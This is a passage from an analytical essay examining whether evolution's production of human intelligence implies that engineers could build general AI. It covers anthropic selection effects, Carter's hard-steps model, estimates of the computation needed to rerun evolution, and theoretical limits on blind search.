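The third premise differs between the two arguments. In the second, it concerns computing power, and Shulman and Bostrom doubted that computers would be powerful enough even after a century of steady progress. In the first, it concerns engineers, and evolution provides no evidence for it. Someone optimistic enough about engineers does not need the evolutionary argument at all, since engineers might solve even problems that defeat evolution. Shulman's slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* give fire, supersonic flight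 and nuclear fission as examples. He treats evolution's record as an upper limit on difficulty and adds that engineers can also use planning and theory.

### The planets with nobody to ask

Both arguments need premise 2. Shulman and Bostrom show that it does not follow from premise 1, although it seems obvious. They describe two possible worlds. In one, small improvements lead smoothly from the first nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life end up with intelligent life. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produces intelligent life. The inhabitants of that planet would still find, as we do, that evolution had produced intelligence there.

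Our existence does not show that intelligence is easy to evolve, because however hard it is, observers exist only where it has evolved. This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias in evidence that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. It does not affect most other traits. If sonar were nearly impossible to evolve, people would probably live on a planet without bats or dolphins that use it, so its presence on Earth is good evidence that it is not very hard to evolve.

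How much the bias matters depends on how an observer should reason about her own existence, and philosophers disagree about that. Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption*, she should reason as if she were a random sample from all the observers in some group, called her reference class. The *Self-Indication Assumption* adds that her existence is evidence for theories on which more observers exist.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people and puts them in rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand and puts them in rooms 1 to 1,000. Each person knows the arrangement but cannot see the other rooms. One of them learns that her room number is 10 or lower and must then estimate how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

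| Rule | Probability of heads before she learns the number | Probability of heads afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Sampling alone | 50% | 99% |
| Self-Sampling with Self-Indication | 1% | 50% |

With the first rule alone, she starts at even odds. After heads, everyone has a low room number, and after tails only one person in a hundred does, so learning that her number is low raises the odds of heads to 100 to 1. With the second rule added, she starts by thinking tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Learning that her number is low then brings her back to even odds.

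In the case of evolution, planets take the place of the rooms. If the reference class is evolved civilisations, then under the Self-Sampling Assumption our existence is not evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve, because every civilisation finds that evolution succeeded, whether such success is common or rare. The evidence has to come from other features of Earth's history.

The Self-Indication Assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, even before we consider evidence from evolutionary history. A world where intelligence evolves easily would contain about 10^1000 times as many civilisations as one where it is hard to evolve, so the assumption makes the easy world 10^1000 times as likely. Even if biologists found evidence favouring the hard world by a trillion trillion to one, someone who applied the assumption consistently would still bet ten billion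 dollars against one cent that intelligence is not hard to evolve.

The rule favours intelligence being easy to evolve only up to a point. If intelligence usually arose early, few observers would live on a planet as old as ours, and neighbouring civilisations might have settled Earth first. A few civilisations could also run computer simulations containing huge numbers of observers, so intelligence might be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system. But the rule still almost excludes the possibility that intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10^1000.

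Many people are suspicious of a conclusion about biology that relies on so little biology. Even more strangely, the rule implies that anyone who gives any nonzero probability, however small, to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that the universe is like that. Defenders accept this consequence, and for them premise 2 is secure. For anyone who finds it unacceptable, the case has to rest on what else evolved on Earth, and when.

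### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The selection effect guarantees that human-level intelligence, along with whatever it required, evolved at least once on our planet, but not that anything evolved twice. *Convergent evolution*, the independent appearance of similar traits in separate lineages, is therefore much better evidence of how easily intelligence evolves than our existence is.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny, wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Its other descendants include earthworms. Octopuses nevertheless developed good memories, visual signals and the use of tools. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago, and a captive crow called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Our last common ancestor with elephants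 lived about 100 million years ago. Elephants use tools and recognise themselves in mirrors, and some researchers rate their abilities as comparable to those of great apes.

So evolving a crow's brain from a worm's nervous system probably took no astronomical luck, or at least none that each lineage needed separately. However, Shulman and Bostrom warn that similar behaviour can come from different designs, and that some designs may not scale up. A chess program beats any human at chess, but nobody can turn it into a general intelligence by enlarging it. If a crow's brain has a similar limit, we can learn little from its cleverness about how hard it was for human intelligence to evolve.

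Birds lack the layered neocortex that mammals have, but circuits in their pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, process sensory information in similar ways. If the two lineages evolved these circuits separately, advanced brains are less likely to depend on one lucky layout.

The lineages all inherited neurons, however, which may have evolved only once and could have been hard to evolve in a way that nobody has noticed. Eyes with very different anatomies evolved in many lineages, a standard example of convergence, yet they all depend on light-sensitive proteins called opsins that the common ancestor already had. An equally obscure feature of the wormlike ancestor might have made later brains possible.

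No other lineage has independently reached human-level intelligence, possibly because the first species to reach it prevents others from following. Humans already occupy the niche of dominant tool-user and have driven many species to extinction. If the first species usually blocks others, most civilisations would find no other intelligent species on their own planet, even if intelligence evolves readily. The absence of a second lineage on Earth would then be weak evidence that the last stage of its evolution is hard.

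### Carter's hard steps

Earth formed about 4.5 billion years ago, and on common estimates the brightening Sun will make it uninhabitable in roughly another billion, so humans appeared late in its habitable period. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that the time evolution needs to produce intelligence and the lifetime of a star should differ greatly, because they depend on unrelated processes. If evolution usually needed far less time than the Sun allows, we should have appeared much earlier. Carter concluded that it usually needs far more. Most planets would then never produce observers, and the few that did would tend to produce them late.

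He supposed that intelligence depends on several *hard steps*, each of which would normally take longer than the whole period in which a planet is habitable. Call that period T. If a step with a tiny, constant chance per year does happen within T, it is about equally likely to happen at any moment. A planet that completes n hard steps is therefore like a line of length T with n points scattered along it at random. The points divide the line into n + 1 gaps, and by symmetry the gaps have the same average length. The average wait for each step is T/(n + 1), and the average time left after the last step is also

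T/(n + 1).

The formula does not include how hard the steps are. The economist Robin Hanson explained this in 1998 with a puzzle about locks. Five locks take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to pick by trial and error, but we hear only about people who open all five within an hour. For those people, the three hardest locks take about the same time, typically 0.2 to 0.3 hours each. Their times would be nearly the same if the hardest lock took a million years on average.

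The habitable time Earth had left when humans arrived gives a rough estimate of the number of hard steps. If a planet completes all n hard steps within its habitable window of length T, the chance that it does so by time t is (t/T)^n. The table assumes a window of 5.5 billion years, of which 4.4 billion had passed when humans arrived.

| Hard steps | Average time left at the end | Chance of finishing with at least 1.1 billion years left |
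|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 billion years | 80% |
| 2 | 1.83 billion years | 64% |
| 4 | 1.10 billion years | 41% |
| 7 | 0.69 billion years | 21% |
| 12 | 0.42 billion years | 7% |
| 100 | 0.05 billion years | 2 in 10 billion |

The evidence fits a handful of hard steps well, is hard to reconcile with a dozen, and rules out a hundred. So luck can't have sped up evolution at every stage.

Estimates of the number of hard steps depend on forecasts of how long Earth will remain habitable. Carter first assumed that about five billion years remained, which suggested only one or two hard steps. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, Carter (2007) lowered the figure to about one billion years and raised the count to between four and eight. He preferred five, or six if life began on Mars. Forecasts from more recent climate models are longer. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of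 the Vegetative Biosphere*, calculate that photosynthetic life could last another 1.8 billion years. Putting that figure into Carter's formula gives two or three hard steps, although large animals might die out well before the last plants.

Intelligence could be rare even if its evolution required few hard steps, because a single step can be arbitrarily improbable, as Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024) point out in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) tried to estimate how improbable the steps are from when life, complex cells, sex and intelligence originated. They found that the typical waiting times probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude, and they give substantial probability to the odds of intelligent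 life evolving being below 1 in 10^24 per habitable planet.

I would put little weight on that last number, because it depends heavily on the starting assumptions. Once the analysis corrects for the selection effect, the dates fit a wait of a trillion years about as well as a wait of 10^50 years. Any preference between the two comes from the prior, the spread of belief before seeing the data. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues spread their prior evenly over orders of magnitude, which is sensible when nobody knows even the rough size of a quantity. But they also had to choose the longest wait to consider, and they acknowledge that this choice is not neutral.

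### Did Earth simply take a long time to get ready?

Carter assumes that no environmental limit delayed the evolution of intelligence. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (published in *Science Advances* in 2025). Earth's early atmosphere had almost no oxygen. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53% to 59% of today's level, and the air reached that reliably only about 400 million years ago, after 91% of Earth's history so far. On this account, humans evolved late because Earth could not support them earlier, and there may have been no hard steps at all.

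If the window for humans opened 400 million years ago and will close a billion years from now, we arrived less than a third of the way through it. Even one hard step would put the average arrival halfway through, so our timing would be no evidence of hard steps.

Biologists also count some transitions as improbable because they seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues give two other explanations. The first success may have taken over the niche and kept out later ones, or other successes may have died out without a trace. Plants and algae descend from a cell that took in a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this event was unique, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had also taken in a photosynthetic bacterium, only 90 to 140 million years ago. *Paulinella* has three known photosynthetic species, compared with more than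 500,000 species of land plants. If it had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that the event had happened twice.

Carter had already considered oxygen in 2007, and argued that its rise may have been part of a hard step rather than an outside delay, because living things produced it. Mills and colleagues answer that once photosynthesis had appeared, the rise of oxygen may have been only a matter of time. They concede that if oxygen's rise was unlikely, a geological version of the hard-steps model would survive, and they don't claim to have refuted Carter.

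In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson grants that any one transition might have been delayed until conditions were right. But he objects that the great transitions are spaced roughly evenly, with gaps about as long as the time Earth has left. Hard steps predict both facts, whereas environmental delays would match the remaining time only by coincidence. He adds that the apparent absence of alien civilisations still needs an explanation, and that if nothing up to our stage was unlikely, some enormous obstacle must lie ahead.

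The point about remaining time is good, but the even spacing supports Hanson's argument less than it seems to. Hard steps produce equal gaps only on average. Mills and colleagues list five candidate steps, and the longest gap between them is only two to three times the shortest. Five points placed at random would have gaps this even only about one time in ten. Earth's history is more regular than the model predicts, perhaps because researchers chose the steps in hindsight.

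Telescopes may eventually help test whether photosynthesis or the rise of oxygen was a hard step. If either was, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be rare on older Earth-like planets, whereas many of these planets should have them if Mills and colleagues are right.

### Which steps would engineers have to repeat?

For machine intelligence, the number of hard steps in our evolution matters less than which steps were hard. An engineer with a computer does not need to invent the cell, photosynthesis or a breathable atmosphere. If those were the hard steps, evolved intelligence could be extremely rare in the universe, and building intelligence could still be manageable.

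The hard-steps model makes it unlikely that several hard steps occurred late in human evolution. Suppose there were five hard steps and the last was human intelligence. The other four would be scattered over the preceding 4.4 billion years, so the chance that any of them fell within the six million years since our split from chimpanzees is about 0.5%. Shulman and Bostrom likewise conclude that at most one hard step occurred in that period. This fits the neuron counts, which show that the human brain is an enlarged but otherwise ordinary primate brain. Shulman and Bostrom mention one gap in the reasoning. A common but inferior kind of nervous system might quickly fill the available niches and block better ones. Most planets would then fail to evolve intelligence, and we could not tell this from the dates of the steps on planets that succeeded.

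Shulman narrows the possibilities to three. First, human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once animals have simple nervous systems. Second, the wormlike ancestor may, by luck, have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. Third, one hard step may separate humans from animals such as crows and chimpanzees. The second possibility is the least worrying for engineers, who can dissect nervous systems to learn how they work. The third is worse, because machines might match a chimpanzee and then stall.

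Language is the obvious candidate for that step. In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) argue that the truly hard transitions were the genetic code and symbolic language. Each requires a code and something that interprets it, and the code and interpreter are useless without each other. The genetic code specifies the molecules that read it, so the two had to develop together. Small independent improvements may not easily produce such an arrangement. The proposal is a conjecture supported by a mathematical model, and nobody knows whether language arose suddenly or through many useful stages. Even if the conjecture is correct, engineers can give a machine language by training it on human writing, whereas our ancestors had no existing language to copy.

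## How much computation would it take to repeat evolution?

The argument from evolutionary algorithms works only if computers will soon be fast enough to repeat our evolution. Most estimates of the computation required fall between 10^41 and 10^51 FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition. The largest known AI training run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The estimates assume that intelligence did not evolve on Earth merely by luck. If it did, engineers might have to repeat the search on many simulated planets.

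### Counting neurons

An evolutionary algorithm has to score every candidate, and scoring usually takes more computation than any other step. To score an animal's intelligence, a computer would have to simulate the animal's brain as it develops, learns and acts. Shulman and Bostrom therefore count neurons rather than organisms. This excludes bacteria and similar cells, which outnumber insects by more than 10^11 to one.

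The estimate starts with 10^19 insects alive at any time, each with as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10^5. That neuron count is deliberately high, since most small insects may have only a few thousand. This gives 10^24 neurons. Allowing another factor of ten for birds, mammals, small crustaceans and other animals brings the total to 10^25. Humans barely change the total, because fewer than ten million people were alive at once before farming, with under 10^18 neurons among them.

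Fitting a billion years of evolution into one year means running these neurons at 10^9 times their natural speed. If a neuron costs 1 FLOPS at natural speed, the whole simulation needs

10^25 × 10^9 × 1 = 10^34 FLOPS.

A more detailed neuron model requires proportionally more computation. The totals in the last column are based on about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds per year.

| Model of the neuron | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS for a one-year run | Total FLOP |
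|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 1.2 × 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Neuron divided into many compartments | 1.2 to 12 billion | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

The total would be the same for a slower run, which would need fewer FLOPS for more years.

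Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS. The upper end matches the table, but the lower end is a thousand times lower than their own inputs imply. It would allow only one operation per neuron every 17 minutes. They may have applied the thousandfold saving for abstract models twice, which would produce exactly that figure.

Correcting the error strengthens their conclusion. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer ran at 10^16 FLOPS, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years. A century at that pace would multiply computing power by about 10^15, which is just enough to reach the original figure of 10^31 but a thousand times short of the corrected 10^34. Their claim that a century of progress would not close the gap therefore holds only with the corrected figure.

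Even the lowest estimate in the table may be too low. Joe Carlsmith's report for Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPS for the human brain, based on the brain's mechanisms. Dividing by 86 billion neurons gives roughly 100 to 1 million FLOPS per neuron, which supports the middle rows. But human neurons have unusually many synapses, so an insect's neurons probably need less computation.

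### The evolution anchor

The best-known estimate comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), which Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI model, one that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used six comparisons with biology, or anchors. The *evolution anchor* gives the largest estimate, and it assumes that engineers' methods are about as efficient as natural selection.

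Her typical ancestor is a nematode, a tiny worm. She assumes 10^21 such animals alive at once, each performing 10^4 FLOPS, over the roughly 10^16 seconds since the first neurons:

10^21 × 10^4 × 10^16 = 10^41 FLOP.

The arithmetic is right, with some rounding. Her date for the first neurons, 600 million years ago, is closer to 1.9 × 10^16 seconds ago, which would double the total. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the number of nematodes alone, which is a factor of a hundred.

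Cotra estimates that all animals together perform 10^25 FLOPS, the same as Shulman and Bostrom's estimate at 1 FLOPS per neuron. This agreement is weak support for either estimate, because two differences cancel out. Cotra assumes about 30 times fewer neurons, with 302 per worm, but about 30 times more FLOPS per neuron. If her FLOPS per neuron applied to Shulman and Bostrom's insects, the total over evolutionary history would be about 10^43 FLOP.

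Cotra did not think a transformative model would need this much computation. She gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10% and assigned another 10% to the possibility that even more would be needed. She could see a case for raising the weight on that possibility to 25%, but not to 50%.

Later reviews of Cotra's report discuss the growth of computing more than evolution. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that the report's central forecast, which put transformative AI in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late, mainly because it underestimated improvements in training methods. Cotra expected these to make each FLOP about 30% more productive every year, but the actual gain was about 200%. Effective computation, which counts both better methods and more hardware, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she expected.

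None of this changes the estimate for evolution. Alexander finds that the forecast barely changes if you keep only the most plausible anchor, a human-sized brain learning tasks that last hours or days. He also gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, which is not Cotra's figure. The researcher Ege Erdil got 10^45 by a different method that starts from the energy Earth receives from the Sun.

### Against the largest training runs

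Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At Cotra's estimated rate, evolution performed that much computation in 50 seconds. Training computation for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence range: fourfold to sixfold).

10^41 FLOP is 2 × 10^14 times the compute used to train Grok 4. If training compute grew fivefold a year, it would reach that level in about 20 years, or in 18 to 24 years across Epoch AI's range of growth rates. It would take about 30 years to reach the compute needed to repeat evolution with Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, and about 36 years with the most detailed neurons.

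These figures show how large the gap is, but they are not forecasts, because the growth almost certainly can't last that long. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training has been rising 3.5-fold a year. After 20 years at that rate, a run that costs $100 million today would cost about 10^19 dollars, around 100,000 times what the whole world produces in a year. Epoch AI expects the trends to continue through 2030, but a training run that followed them would use something like 10^30 FLOP that year, still about a hundred billion times too little.

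About a third of the scaling since 2018 came from longer training runs. This source of growth will run out sooner, and Epoch AI warns that growth could slow after 2027 as a result. The supply of chips is also growing more slowly than the computation used in the largest runs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the computation used in training runs grew only that fast, it would be 36 years before a run reached 10^41 FLOP.

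Developers don't always want the biggest training run they could afford. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies putting much of their computing into experiments with better training recipes. It adds that Grok 4 did not seem markedly better than smaller rivals. Even if there were enough computation to repeat evolution, someone would have to prefer an evolutionary search to every other use of the machines.

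### What engineers could leave out

Engineers can skip the evolution of cells and their chemistry, but this does not lower the estimates above, which already exclude that evolution because they count only neurons.

Further savings would have to come from a better search. Natural selection favored intelligence only when it led to more offspring, and often it did not. A cleverer animal may take longer to grow up, and in a dangerous place it may die before it can use what it has learned. Much selection also went into the contest between parasites and immune systems, which did not improve intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that engineers could set a series of gradually harder intelligence tests and stop producing kinds of mutation that have always been fatal. Cotra adds that population sizes depended on how many animals a habitat could feed, and were probably far larger than an efficient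 search would need.

Shulman and Bostrom think such improvements would save many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but "for aught we know" the number could be 5, 10 or 25. Applied to Cotra's 10^41 FLOP, these savings leave 10^36, 10^31 or 10^16. One modern AI chip can do 10^16 FLOP in about ten seconds, so if that were enough, somebody would probably have evolved a general intelligence by now. But if the simulation needed the most detailed neurons, a saving of 25 orders would reduce the total from 4 × 10^51 to 4 × 10^26, about the size of Grok 4's training run. The unknown saving therefore matters more than the choice of neuron model in the table, which changes the total by up to ten orders of magnitude.

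Cotra offers some evidence that the savings are large. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. At her main estimate of the rate, evolution's animals did that much computation in a hundredth of a second, so if engineers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first tiny jellyfish-like creatures. This is good evidence that engineers can be more efficient than evolution, but weak evidence that they could do so by evolving things, because AlphaStar learned partly from human games and relied on gradient descent instead of blind variation.

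### The price of a world to live in

Other corrections raise the total. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, objects that a simulation of evolution has to compute the animals' environment as well as their neurons, just as a program that learns Go needs a board as well as a network. He could not say how detailed the environment must be. His low-end example is the video game Minecraft, which needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOPS, and his high-end example is a whole planet with a complex atmosphere.

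Running one Minecraft world for 10^16 seconds would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which is negligible compared with 10^41. But one world could not hold 10^21 worms. If every worm needed its own world, the total would rise to 5 × 10^48 FLOP. For an agent with a human-sized brain, at 10^15 FLOPS, its own Minecraft world would add only 0.05% to the computation. So the environment could take most of the computation in simulating huge numbers of tiny animals, but it would matter much less in a search that used fewer, larger brains.

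Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the simulated world would need to be realistic. They think an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning might work better than a copy of nature, and that testing an animal's competence could often take far less computation than its brain would perform in a lifetime. Using robots in the real world would remove the need to simulate physics, but the robots could not be sped up, and the search might take millions of years.

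In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to determine how simple the simulated world could be, but made little progress in about 15 hours of work. They also noted that an estimate based on the simplest sufficient world reflects how much computation people suppose evolution might have taken, rather than how much it actually took. At the other extreme, one blogger in their review estimated that simulating every molecule on Earth would take 10^60 FLOP. Erdil, also cited in their review, suggested that luck in Earth's history could add as much as six orders of magnitude to the estimate.

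Ahuja and Schmidt's own estimate avoids simulating a world by starting from energy. Erdil had converted energy into computation at the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit. Ahuja and Schmidt instead used the efficiency of the human brain or body, and arrived at upper bounds of 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40 FLOP. The agreement with Cotra's estimate is suspicious, because all the sunlight that reached Earth in 10^16 seconds, converted at the brain's efficiency, would come to nearly 10^47 FLOP. To get bounds as low as theirs, one has to count only about a millionth of that sunlight, and that choice is as debatable as any choice of neuron model.

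### Would anyone need to rerun evolution?

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes thinks nobody will run the computation that these estimates describe. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he compares the genome to the code that engineers write for a learning program. A person's lifetime of learning corresponds to the program's training, and the adult corresponds to the trained model. The engineers replace evolution in this comparison because they write the code themselves.

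His first reason is historical. The Wright brothers borrowed ideas from soaring birds, but they did not breed generations of flying machines. He adds that people also invented all the well-known learning algorithms directly. His second reason is that automated search works best on programs that need little computation but are very complicated, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can occupy a supercomputer for weeks but rest on a few simple principles. A search that had to run a full course of learning to score each candidate would be extremely slow. The winning algorithm would probably also run slowly, because neither its programmers nor their software tools could analyse it well enough to speed it up.

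If Byrnes is right, the relevant quantity is closer to the computation in one lifetime of learning. Cotra puts this at 10^15 FLOPS for 10^9 seconds, or 10^24 FLOP, which is 10^17 times less than her figure for evolution. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much computation as her lifetime figure.

The lifetime figure leaves out the computation needed to find the genome. Babies may be born with expectations about faces, objects and language that evolution produced, and Cotra doubts that engineers could quickly write something equivalent. A design with one adjustable parameter for each byte of the genome would have less than a millionth as many parameters as an ordinary neural network doing as much computation as a brain. She estimated that if the genome's size determined the cost of training, teaching a model the size of a mouse brain to pick up new video games as it played should have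 cost about $2.25 million in 2020, but nobody had managed it despite various attempts.

Byrnes considers the related objection that if a simple learning algorithm were enough, researchers would already have found it. He answers that in 2015 nobody had invented the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and that better algorithms presumably remain to be found. He suggests that evolution took so long because a capable learning algorithm also needs a large enough brain and a culture full of ideas. Early humans had little reason to share ideas without an audience or to listen when nobody was sharing.

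Automated search does sometimes produce learning algorithms, which is a harder objection for Byrnes. Researchers who work on "meta-learning" do this deliberately, but Byrnes replies that they mostly adjust a few settings inside a design that people wrote, which he accepts. He concedes more about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The trained network could itself be called a learning algorithm, because its later layers use what its earlier layers have just computed, an ability that no engineer designed. He doubted that this kind of learning would be enough for general intelligence. That doubt is less convincing now that, as Astral Codex Ten notes, AI systems are completing tasks that take people hours.

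GPT-3 is a poor precedent for rerunning evolution. Its engineers chose the architecture, trained it on human writing, and used gradient descent to find the weights. Automated search produced much of the design, as Byrnes's critics would expect, but the search was not blind, and it used a tiny fraction of even the lowest estimate of evolution's computation.

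## What does theory say about the limits of blind search?

Mathematicians and computer scientists have used simplified models to study how much computation a blind search needs and on which problems it can work at all. Estimates of how much computation evolution performed leave both questions open. The results from these models are precise, but each depends on strong assumptions, and most disputes are about whether real genomes and machines satisfy them.

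### No search method is best at everything

In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, where a problem is any rule that assigns scores to designs. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) explains that the theorem assumes finitely many designs and scores and gives every rule equal weight in the average. The comparison excludes repeated tests of the same design.

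A small example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose three designs, A, B and C, can each score 0 or 1, which gives eight possible scoring rules. A search for a design that scores 1 succeeds on the first test under four of the rules, on the second under two, on the third under one, and never under the rule that gives every design 0. These counts are the same whatever order the designs are tested in. Using earlier scores to choose the next design does not help either, because an untested design scores 1 under exactly half of the rules that fit those scores. For the same reason, a searcher who always moves to the worst neighbouring design does as well, on average, as one who always moves to the best.

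William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design, used the theorem to argue that evolution cannot beat random guessing. The biologist Claus Wilke gives the standard reply in a blog post (Wilke (2014), in *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*) that evolution operates only on biological fitness landscapes, which tend to be fairly smooth, rather than on all possible landscapes.

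A later version of the theorem gives the exact condition under which this reply works. According to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, all methods tie on a set of equally likely problems only if the set is "closed under permutation". This means that shuffling the scores among the designs in any problem in the set always produces a problem that is also in the set. With three designs and two scores, 15 of the 255 possible sets of problems meet this condition. With ten designs and two scores, only 2,047 of about 10^308 do.

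Real problems rarely come in such sets, because similar designs usually have similar scores and shuffling the scores destroys that pattern. In the 100-bit puzzle, strings that differ by one bit have nearly equal scores, but after a shuffle, a string with 99 correct bits could score 12.

Wolpert and Macready's no-free-lunch theorem doesn't rule out evolving general intelligence. The theorem averages over all possible problems, nearly all of which have no pattern to learn, but a generally intelligent machine only has to cope with the problems our world presents. The theorem also doesn't show that engineers would do better than blind search, since knowledge improves a search only if it fits the problem.

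### Searching a flat plain

*The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) analyzes how long a population takes to discover a function it does not yet have at all, such as a new working gene, and how that time grows with L, the number of letters in the DNA sequence. A search takes *polynomial time* if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of L, such as L^3. It takes *exponential time* if each added letter multiplies the number of steps by some factor greater than one. For 1,000 letters, L^3 is a billion, whereas 2^L is about 10^301.

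Their main model has one ideal sequence, and a sequence works if at most a fraction c of its letters differ from the ideal. All other sequences are equally fit, so the population drifts at random until it finds one that works. If c is below 3/4, the search takes exponential time.

The threshold follows from the four-letter alphabet of DNA. Suppose half the letters are wrong. Half of all mutations hit a wrong letter, but only a third of those correct it, because the letter can change to any of three others and only one is right. The other half hit a correct letter and always make it wrong. The population therefore moves away from the target three times as often as it moves closer. The two balance only when three quarters of the letters are wrong.

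The supplement, *Detailed proofs for “The time scale of evolutionary innovation”*, gives these average search times:

| Fraction of letters that may be wrong | Generations for 100 letters | Generations for 1,000 letters |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 10^18 | 6 × 10^170 |
| 1/2 | 74 million | 10^65 |
| 3/4 | 183 | 2,666 |

Bacteria have had at most about 10^14 generations. The middle row is surprising because roughly 10^538 different sequences work when half of 1,000 letters may be wrong, yet they are such a small share of the 10^602 possible sequences that drift almost never reaches one. Even 10^24 independent populations searching in parallel would have less than one chance in 10^26 of succeeding within 10^14 generations. Recombination, the mixing of genes from two parents, speeds up the search by at most a factor proportional to the sequence length L, which is far too little to offset a search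 time that grows exponentially with L.

Chatterjee and colleagues propose that evolution keeps search times polynomial by repeatedly starting close to the target, which they call a *regeneration process*. Gene duplication could do this if it keeps producing spare copies of a gene that already does something similar. Suppose each copy has length L and starts k mutations from the target. The chance that the next k mutations are all the right ones is at least 1/(4L)^k, so L × (4L)^k starts almost guarantee success. With L = 1,000 and k = 2, that is 16 billion starts, which is feasible for bacteria. With k = 6, it is about 4 × 10^24. The time is polynomial in L for fixed k, but practical only if k is small.

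Wilke calls this tautological. He argues that the model takes exponential time because it assumes a flat fitness landscape around the targets, and that the regeneration process only removes that assumption. He adds that bacteria and simulated organisms have evolved complex new functions within a few thousand generations, and that by one estimate 18 human genes have arisen from non-coding DNA since our split from chimpanzees.

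He is right that only evidence about real landscapes can settle how long evolution needs, but the mathematics is still informative because the supplement also covers landscapes that slope towards the target. Suppose the alphabet has two letters and a helpful mutation is r times as likely to take hold as a harmful one. The equations then imply that the population settles where a fraction 1/(1 + r) of the letters is wrong. If r is 9, it stalls with 10% wrong. Getting substantially closer takes exponential time, because near the target far more of the possible mutations are harmful than helpful. The searcher in the 100-bit puzzle avoided this only because it rejected every harmful flip.

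Engineers can arrange regeneration by saving a good design and restarting from it as often as they like, but they need a starting design that is already close to what they want.

### Peaks that are too far to climb to

A population on a slope can also fail to reach the top in a reasonable time. *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (Kaznatcheev, 2019) traces this to *epistasis*, where the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present, as in the puzzle with paired bits.

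Biologists had usually assumed that evolution reaches a local optimum quickly and that the difficulty is getting off it again. Kaznatcheev shows that the climb itself can take exponentially many steps. A small example shows how an uphill path can be longer than it needs to be. Take the three-bit strings

000 → 001 → 011 → 111 → 110

and let the score rise by one at each step, with every other string scoring zero. No single flip skips ahead, so a searcher that starts at 000 needs four steps to reach a string only two flips away. With 100 bits, paths like this can be more than 10^29 steps long.

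Kaznatcheev finds the same problem in landscapes that look less contrived. They have a compact description, and each gene interacts with only a few others. Some have a single peak and no traps, yet a population that adopts one beneficial mutation at a time cannot reach the peak in polynomial time. On some more rugged landscapes, no evolutionary process of any kind can reach even a local optimum quickly. This stronger result depends on an unproven assumption that most computer scientists accept, similar to the assumption that some puzzles are much harder to solve than to check.

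This limit applies to engineers too. If the assumption is true, no efficient algorithm can find local optima on all such landscapes. An engineer can do better than blind search only by knowing something special about the particular landscape.

Failing to reach the peak also has an advantage, because a population on a hard landscape can keep improving for as long as it exists, even if the environment never changes. Kaznatcheev suggests that hard landscapes may occur at every scale from single genes to animals with costly learning, as in the Baldwin effect, but acknowledges that how common they are in nature is an open question for experiments.

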